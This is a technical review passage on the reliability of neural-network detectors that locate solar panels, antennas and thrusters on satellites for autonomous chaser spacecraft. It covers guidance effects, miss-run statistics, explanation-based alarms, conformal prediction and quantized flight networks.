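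Voting can strengthen an error that all the views share. If YOLOv5 gives a false antenna a confidence of 0.4 and every view repeats the mistake, the group's purity is 1, and step 3 raises the confidence to 1. Guidance software that relies on confident detections would then rely completely on this one. Voting also can't recover a thruster that the detector misses from every angle, because no group forms. The green screen had removed the room from these photographs, so the test can't show how voting would affect a false panel detection on a table.

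The method is also slow. YOLOv5 processes 2 to 5 images per second on a small computer, so 64 extra views take 13 to 32 seconds, plus the time to draw them. The method could therefore suit a chaser mapping its target after an inspection orbit better than one making its final approach.

### Large pretrained vision models

A more recent approach starts from a large network that has already learned general visual features from huge collections of ordinary images. In *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, Church and Nikolian (2026) used the 840-million-parameter version of Meta's DINOv3. They kept its original weights fixed and used about 48,000 synthetic images of Tango to train small additions to those weights and a new output stage that marks 11 known points on the satellite. A standard geometric calculation turns those points into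 a position and orientation.

On the SPEED+ laboratory photographs, the mean rotation error was 1.17 degrees under the light boxes and 1.56 degrees under the sunlamp. The best earlier results were 1.75 and 2.66 degrees. The method failed on 13 of the 9,531 photographs, often because they were nearly black or full of glare.

Pretraining alone wasn't enough. When Church and Nikolian trained only the output stage of a 300-million-parameter DINOv3, the errors were 15.5 and 24.5 degrees. With the small additions, the errors fell to 1.9 and 2.3 degrees. A conventional network of 22 million parameters scored 3.6 and 5.2 degrees. Size and adaptation both mattered. The result is strong evidence that a network can learn from renderings and still work with real cameras and harsh light.

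Church and Nikolian also used the laboratory photographs to choose some settings, as Mahendrakar and colleagues did, but they checked the effect of doing so. They chose settings on the even-numbered photographs, scored a single model on the odd-numbered ones, and got 1.22 and 1.52 degrees.

The result doesn't show whether such a model could find the components of an unknown satellite. As in Park and D'Amico's tests, the satellite was the same in training and testing, and the images were already cropped around it. The network also looked for 11 predefined points, whose fixed arrangement in space helps the geometric calculation reject impossible answers. This check isn't available for an unknown satellite, because the number and position of components such as antennas aren't known in advance. Adaptation to unseen spacecraft structures without labelled examples is still little studied, according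 to *GeoDistill-Refine* (2026).

In these tests, pretrained models detected whole satellites much better than satellite parts. Hicsonmez, Sosa and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Free Spacecraft Detection and Segmentation using Vision Language Models*, gave Grounded-SAM 2 the prompt "spacecraft", with no training on satellites. Its average precision at an IoU of 0.5 was between 0.91 and 0.98 on four sets of laboratory images. When Welsh and colleagues prompted a similar model, SAM3, to find thrusters, it scored 0.081. It also confused antenna booms with structural struts, and combining several prompts made the results worse by adding false detections. Welsh and colleagues expect that models will need training on spacecraft images to find small parts reliably.

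Hicsonmez and colleagues then used the large model's outlines as labels to train a small, fast model. This raised average precision for whole spacecraft by up to 10 points. A small model trained this way to detect components would learn from labels that omit most of the thrusters.

The obvious next experiment is to adapt DINOv3 to the labelled components in the Web Satellite Dataset and test it on the Florida mock-up. The hardware may allow this, since one pass through the 840-million-parameter network took 0.13 seconds on a 32-watt Nvidia Jetson computer. However, the most accurate version needs 12 passes per image.

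### The retest

After any correction, the engineer should test the detector on photographs that were not used to find the fault or choose the fix. These should include satellites absent from its training data. *GABI* (2026), a study of spacecraft outlines, left two spacecraft out of training because their shapes differed strongly from the rest, and then tested on those two. A component detector should be tested the same way, preferably on more than two new designs.

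The engineer should train the old and new detectors several times each and test them on the same photographs. Church and Nikolian trained their best single model three times with different random seeds, and its error under the sunlamp ranged from 1.49 to 1.79 degrees. If a correction improves the score by no more than the usual difference between runs, it may have had no effect.

The next step is to repeat on both detectors the causal checks that identified the fault. If the table caused the false panel, the corrected detector should give the same boxes whether the table is visible or covered. It should also still find the real panels, because a detector that simply reports fewer panels overall will drop some real ones along with the false one. A PEEK map can't replace covering the table, because the table can be bright on the map without affecting the boxes.

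The correction may also have caused new errors that an average can hide. When the rule-based classifier relabelled YOLOv5's boxes, overall recall rose from 0.362 to 0.381, but the detector lost nearly all the antennas it had found before. Varying the backgrounds could do similar damage if it removed a cue that had been helping the detector. To find such losses, the engineer can list every object that the old detector found and the new one missed. If recall rises from 60 objects in 100 to 66, the new detector may have gained ten and lost four. If all four are antennas in hard sidelight, the correction has made the detector worse at finding antennas in that light.

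Fixing that blind spot means changing the detector again. The photographs that revealed the problem will then have been used to tune it, so the next test needs new photographs.

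## Deciding what the detector may do in orbit

Even a corrected detector will make mistakes, so engineers have to decide which of its outputs the guidance software may use to steer the spacecraft. That decision depends on how the software would react to a wrong bounding box.

### From a wrong box to a wrong move

The Florida group's guidance system, MARVIN, turns detected parts into forces on the chaser. Mahendrakar, Holmberg and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Rendezvous with Non-cooperative Target Objects with Swarm Chasers and Observers*, tested it with three small drones in place of chasers. A stereo camera gives the positions of five points in each detected box, one at the centre and one near each corner. Points on a body attract the chaser, and points on a solar panel repel it. With the settings from the tests, a single point d metres away gives a motionless chaser this acceleration:

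panel point: 0.015 × (2 − d), away from the point

body point: 0.1 × d, towards the point

The software adds up the effects of all the points. Other terms slow the chaser during its approach and keep chasers apart. The table shows how one point on a real panel would affect the chaser, depending on the detector's output.

| Detector's output | Panel 1 metre away | Panel 3 metres away |
|---|---|---|
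| "Solar panel" | 0.015 away | 0.015 towards |
| Nothing | No effect | No effect |
| "Body" | 0.1 towards | 0.3 towards |

If the detector misses the panel at 1 metre, the chaser loses the push that would have steered it around the panel. Mislabelling the panel as "body" is worse, because it replaces that push with a pull nearly seven times as strong.

The designers made panel points attract the chaser from beyond 2 metres to stop it from drifting away from the target. That works for real panels, which are attached to the target, but a false panel could be anywhere. If the detector labelled a table 3 metres away as a solar panel and all five panel points acted on the chaser, their combined pull would be about 0.075, three-quarters of the pull of a body point 1 metre away. Within 2 metres, the same false panel would push the chaser away. These effects follow from the equation and its settings;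 the drone tests did not measure them.

Detecting a panel that isn't there usually wastes time and fuel, while missing a real one can lead to a collision, so the two errors need different limits. One way to set them is to give each class its own confidence threshold. If p is the probability that a box really contains a panel, and missing a panel is 99 times as bad as flying around an imaginary one, the box is worth keeping when 99p > 1 − p, which means p > 0.01. For docking surfaces, a false detection is the worse error. If touching the wrong surface is 99 times as bad as passing up a good one, the chaser should approach only when the probability that the surface is the right one is above 0.99.

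These thresholds apply to true probabilities, but a detector's confidence may be far from the true probability on unfamiliar images, so engineers would first have to measure how often boxes at each confidence level are correct. A very low threshold could also fill the map with false panels and leave no path to the target. Two practical limits are the longest time a real panel may be missing from the map and the share of approaches that false panels may block or divert.

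The drone tests were encouraging for the guidance method but provide little evidence about the detector. In 13 tests with three drones each, 32 of the 39 drones docked, three ended up waiting near the target and four failed. Mahendrakar and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to hardware, such as malfunctioning motion sensors. However, the drones needed overhead lights, which caused missed detections in many of the tests with a rotating target. The single camera view was also too unreliable for placing the docking points, so the software set them from the target's dimensions, which a chaser would not know for an unknown satellite. In earlier trials, drones had hit the solar panels, partly because the detector's output was uncertain while the target turned.

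The docking check was also lenient. A drone counted as docked after staying within half a metre of a docking point for two 0.25-second cycles. The detector processed 2 images per second, so the decision could depend on a single image. The group later reduced the distance to 0.3 metres and required ten cycles, long enough for about five images.

### Why ten frames are not ten separate chances

A detector that misses a part in one frame may find it in the next. If it finds the part in a fraction r of frames and the frames are independent, the chance of missing it n times in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. For solar panels, with a recall of 0.363, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.637¹⁰, or about 1.1%. For thrusters, with a recall of 0.010, it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The chaser would need 459 independent frames for a 99% chance of finding a thruster at least once, which would take almost four minutes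 at 2 frames per second.

The figure for panels is too optimistic because neighbouring frames show the same satellite in the same light from almost the same angle. The separate recall figures that Mahendrakar and colleagues report for the three panel designs imply a chance of ten misses of 0.015% for longitudinal panels, 2.3% for horizontal ones and 12% for ten-sided ones. If the chaser is equally likely to meet each design, the overall chance is 4.8%, more than four times the first estimate. Any variation in recall between conditions raises the overall chance, because the hard cases raise the chance of a long run of misses by more than the easy cases lower it.

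Viewing angle could matter even more. Suppose the detector always finds a panel during 36.3% of each turn and never finds it during the remaining 229 degrees, so its recall is still 0.363. If the target turns at 5 degrees per second and the detector runs at 5 frames per second, ten frames cover only 9 degrees. All ten would fall within those 229 degrees for about 220 of the 360 degrees of possible starting angles, which makes the chance of ten misses 61%. A faster computer would not help, because the ten frames would cover an even smaller angle.

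The Florida recall figures don't show how close the real detector comes to this extreme. Engineers could find out by recording the longest run of misses for each component, design and lighting setting. Guidance engineers can use a result such as "up to 20 seconds without detecting the antenna" directly to calculate how far the chaser could travel in that time.

### Explanations as on-board alarms

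PEEK is fast enough to run on every frame, but during a final approach nobody would be on the chaser to look at its maps. Sending the maps to the ground would bring back the delay that made an on-board detector necessary. An explanation would be useful in flight only if software reduced it to a number and compared that number with a threshold.

Engineers could set a threshold on the PEEK intensity in areas without boxes. A bright area there might be a missed component, but it might also be an air vent or the Earth. To choose the threshold, they would need many labelled frames with and without missed components. If the intensity is similar in both groups, no threshold will work. PEEK intensity also depends on the size of the network's activations, so a threshold set under one lamp might be wrong in brighter light.

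False alarms add up quickly over a video. A ten-minute approach at 2 frames per second has 1,200 frames, so a 5% false alarm rate per frame would produce 60 false alarms. To average no more than one per approach, the rate would have to be about 0.08% or lower.

The fail-safe that White described in 2024 would go further, using PEEK to recover correct outputs that the network failed to give. A US Army research centre funded the group to work on this, but neither the PEEK paper by Meni and colleagues nor the abstract of Meni's dissertation reports a test of it. PEEK maps contain no boxes or class labels, so a fail-safe would need another step to turn a bright area into a detection, such as an antenna at a particular position. A convincing test would count both the missed parts the fail-safe recovered and the correct detections it spoiled.

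Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2025), in *Robust adversarial attacks detection for deep learning based relative pose estimation*, used a different kind of explanation, SHAP values, to automatically detect images that an attacker had manipulated. They trained a network to estimate the position and orientation of the satellite Jason-1, then altered its input images with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error. People can hardly see the changes. A second network, designed for sequences, learned to tell normal images from manipulated ones using the pose network's SHAP values. Its accuracy was 99.21% in simulation and averaged 96.29% on laboratory data.

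The result shows that software can analyse an explanation without human help, but not that the alarm would respond to a hard shadow, an unfamiliar antenna or the Earth in the background. Wang and colleagues trained the alarm to recognise one kind of calculated disturbance, and natural changes may affect the SHAP values quite differently. The alarm might fail to flag a shadow that causes a miss, or flag harmless glare as an attack.

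Even for attacks, 96.29% accuracy could mean that most alarms are false. Suppose 1 frame in 1,000 is manipulated, and the alarm is equally accurate on normal and manipulated frames. In 1,000 frames, it would raise about 37 false alarms and usually catch the one manipulated frame, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be real.

An alarm trained on the detector's own misses comes closer to what a chaser needs. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) presents one for a YOLOv8 detector that looks for people. The alarm compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model and a predecessor of DINOv3. It converts each set of features into a vector of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two vectors. Training makes the angle small for images in which the detector found everyone and large for images in which it missed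 someone.

Zimmermann and colleagues set the alarm's threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on familiar photographs, then measured the detector's recall on the images that did not trigger it. On familiar photographs, recall rose from 64.3% to 84.5%. On six sets of unfamiliar images, including sketches, cartoons and bad weather, average recall rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar images, which contradicts its results table.

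The alarm therefore worked much less well on the kind of images where a chaser would need it most. It also doesn't locate the missed person, and it requires running a second large network. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest checking only some frames to save computation. That could be enough to catch a long-lasting blind spot, if the alarm can detect it at all.

### Safeguards that do not depend on explanations

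A second sensor can reveal an obstacle without identifying it. *Sliding Mode Control Techniques and Artificial Potential Field for Dynamic Collision Avoidance* (2019) describes a guidance method that detects obstacles at a range of about 300 metres with lidar, which measures distance using laser pulses. Guidance software could treat every surface the lidar measures as a hazard unless the detector has identified it as a body. A missed panel would then still repel the chaser, whereas in MARVIN an undetected part has no effect. A panel mislabelled as a body would remain dangerous because the software would not treat it as a hazard.

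Park and D'Amico point out that lidar needs more space, mass and power than a camera. Stereo cameras suit small satellites better, but they need careful calibration, and measuring long distances requires a wide gap between the lenses. Extra sensors also introduce errors. In one MARVIN test, uncertain depth measurements from the stereo camera caused drones to collide. In another, the laboratory's tracking cameras misidentified reflective foil on the target as a drone.

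Combining frames over time helps with intermittent misses. If the software stores the location of a detected panel, the chaser can still avoid that panel when the detector misses it in several later frames. The rules for adding parts to the map and removing them should reflect how much harm each kind of error could do. A possible hazard could go on the map after one detection and come off only after many clear views without it, while a docking surface would need many consistent detections before the chaser approached it. Combining frames does not help with a panel that the detector never finds, and it can keep a false panel on the map permanently if the detector repeatedly reports it.

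Checks over time are stronger when they use physical knowledge of how the target moves. In earlier work, Park and D'Amico passed a network's pose measurements to a Kalman filter, which predicts the target's motion and weighs each new measurement against the prediction. The filter tracked a known satellite reliably even though the network was less accurate on unfamiliar images. A similar filter could reject a detected panel that jumped 2 metres between frames, but it would be less likely to reject a false panel that moved smoothly with the target.

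Another safeguard is to let the system abstain when it is unsure, as SpY's "unknown" label is meant to do. This works only if the chaser responds safely. MARVIN's equation has no term for unknown parts, so a part labelled "unknown" would have no more effect than a missed one. The guidance software would have to treat the part as a hazard or stop the approach until a better view was available.

Keeping a greater distance gives the detector more time to recover. The chaser should stay at least this far from any place where an undetected part might be:

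minimum distance = approach speed × longest blind time + stopping distance

With the 229-degree blind arc from the earlier example and a target turning at 5 degrees per second, the longest blind time is 46 seconds. A chaser approaching at 5 centimetres per second would travel 2.3 metres in that time. If the target turned at 1.5 degrees per second, the chaser would travel 7.6 metres. If the target did not turn, the blind time could last indefinitely, and the chaser would have to fly around it to get a different view.

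MARVIN already includes a safety margin. It moves the attracting and repelling points outwards from the target's centre by a factor of 1.75, so a panel point 1 metre from the centre acts as if it were 1.75 metres away. But the software can't do this for a panel the detector missed.

### Prediction regions for uncertain positions

A position estimate is safer to use if it comes with a region that is likely to contain the true position. Conformal prediction is a way to calculate such regions from a network's past errors. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, applied it to the satellite Tango. Their network marks 11 known points on the satellite, and the method then works as follows:

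1. Run the network on labelled images that it did not train on. For each point, multiply the distance between the predicted and true positions by the network's confidence, and keep the largest result for each image. This score is high when the network is confident and wrong.
2. Sort the scores and choose a threshold, τ, that about 90% of them do not exceed. With 99 images, τ is the 90th smallest score.
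3. In a new image, draw a circle around each predicted point with a radius of τ divided by the confidence. If τ is 8 pixels and the confidence is 0.4, the radius is 20 pixels.
4. Keep every pose of the satellite that puts all 11 points inside their circles.

If the new images come from the same source as the labelled ones, the set of poses that fit all the circles contains the true pose at least 90% of the time. An empty set serves as a warning. A set that looks normal but excludes the true pose is dangerous because it gives no warning.

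In practice, the labelled images are synthetic and the new ones are photographs. The network makes larger errors on photographs, so circles based on synthetic images are too small. Chenni and colleagues therefore used an image-translation network to make the synthetic images look like the laboratory photographs without moving the satellite, so the labels stayed valid. They then recalculated τ from the translated images. These are the results on the SPEED+ laboratory photographs for a target of 90%, with CycleGAN as the translation network.

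| Photographs | Images used to set τ | True pose in the set | Empty set | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light boxes | Synthetic | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| Light boxes | Translated | 93.6% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Sunlamp | Synthetic | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| Sunlamp | Translated | 92.9% | 4.2% | 2.9% |

The improvement came with a loss of precision. In two sample photographs, the typical radius of the circles grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. Under the light boxes, the median error of the average position in the set rose from 2.6 to 11.8 centimetres. Larger regions are safer, but they leave the chaser less room to manoeuvre.

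The 90% guarantee also no longer strictly applies, because translated images differ from photographs. The translation networks trained on unlabelled copies of the test photographs, which a mission would not have in advance. The photographs showed a mock-up, not a satellite in orbit. Chenni and colleagues leave sequences of images to future work. The silent failures made up only 2.9% of the images, but they could occur one after another during an approach.

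A component detector could use a similar method to add a margin around each box, and the chaser could stay outside the enlarged area. This would help when a box is badly placed, but not when the detector misses an antenna, because there is no box to enlarge. The 11-point consistency check also relies on knowing the satellite's shape.

### The compressed network needs its own tests

Flight computers often can't run a network as it was trained, so engineers shrink it, commonly by storing its numbers with 8 bits instead of 32. This leaves only 256 possible values. If a layer's outputs range from 0 to 51, those values are 0.2 apart, and a weak response of 0.09 becomes 0, even if it was all that distinguished a dim antenna from the background.

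In *Hardware-Accelerated Instance Segmentation for Resource-Constrained Space Robotics with Criticality Analysis*, Shete, Kücüker and colleagues (2026) measured the loss for a YOLOv8 network that outlines rocks and craters for a small lunar rover.

| Version | mAP |
|---|---|
| Original, 32 bits | 0.802 |
| 8 bits, random calibration images | 0.749 |
| The same, with correction of systematic shifts | 0.768 |
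| 8 bits, selected calibration images and the correction | 0.786 |

The conversion software uses calibration images to choose the range of values for each layer. Shete and colleagues selected images that produced the most varied activity in the network. This selection and the correction together recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy.

The remaining loss of 0.016 is an average, so it can hide a larger loss in one class. In a detector with four classes, the same drop could mean that one class lost 0.064 and the others lost nothing. The selection method also favours images with varied activity over nearly uniform or underexposed ones. Dark images are among the most important for a satellite detector, so engineers should check them separately.

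The conversion changed more than the network's precision. The rover's processor did not support some operations, so the researchers replaced the activation function and redesigned a part that weights features by importance. A PEEK map of the original network would describe activations that the flight version does not produce, so engineers would have to repeat the maps, the causal checks and the recall tests on the version that will fly. D-RISE would suit this well because, unlike Grad-CAM, it does not need gradients, which software compiled for a flight processor may not provide.

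Radiation can change the network again after launch by flipping bits in memory. Shete and colleagues ranked the rover's software components by multiplying each one's exposure to such faults by their severity. Protecting the most critical components reduced the total score by 31.7%, though this score is relative and not a probability of failure. A chaser could also periodically run the detector on a stored test image and compare the boxes with the known result, which would reveal some faults before an approach.

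### Space-sector guidance and flight experience

The European Space Agency (ESA) has begun to collect guidance on explaining AI systems. In *Towards Explainable and Secure AI for Space Mission Operations*, Kotowski, Wilczyński and colleagues (2025) describe a catalogue of explanation methods for tables, images, text and time series, with separate sections for users, developers and researchers. They want explanations to help people find faults, audit decisions and support certification.

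The project's closest parallel to a satellite component detector is a tool for explaining how a network finds ships in radar images. Developers can choose from six explanation methods to look for the causes of "ghost ships", detections where there is no ship. They can also compare networks trained on raw and processed images. The software gives human operators more information and is not meant to replace them, so it suits work on the ground much better than the last minutes of an approach.

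The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) published a machine-learning handbook in November 2024. According to Kotowski and colleagues, the handbook treats explainability as crucial for putting AI into operation. They say the catalogue will help update the handbook and prepare checklists for ESA's AI projects. Their paper sets no minimum score for the faithfulness of an explanation, so a project could meet a checklist's explainability requirement with heat maps that nobody had tested.

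Flight experience is limited. Kotowski and colleagues describe AI for space operations as still at a fairly low level of readiness and not widely adopted. Park and D'Amico name RemoveDEBRIS, ADRAS-J and ClearSpace-1 among the debris-removal missions that call for autonomous close approaches, but they don't report that a learned component detector guided any of them. They report that their pose network takes at most 40 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a computer similar to some that have flown on satellites, so speed is becoming less of an obstacle than the shortage of labelled images from real approaches.

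The evidence supports giving a detector like the Florida group's some tasks but not others.

| Task | Most serious error | Suitable now? |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting images for people on the ground to examine | Overlooking an important part | Yes, if people also examine a random sample of the other images |
| Adding hazards to the map | A false panel that blocks or diverts the approach | Yes, if the software limits how far one detection can move the chaser |
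| Choosing a docking surface | A panel labelled "body" | Only with confirmation from people or an independent check |
| Declaring an area free of hazards | A missed panel or antenna | No |

Engineers would need to test the flight version of a detector on several satellites absent from its training data before using it to declare an area safe. In those tests, the longest run of misses would have to be short enough for the chaser to stop before reaching the undetected part.
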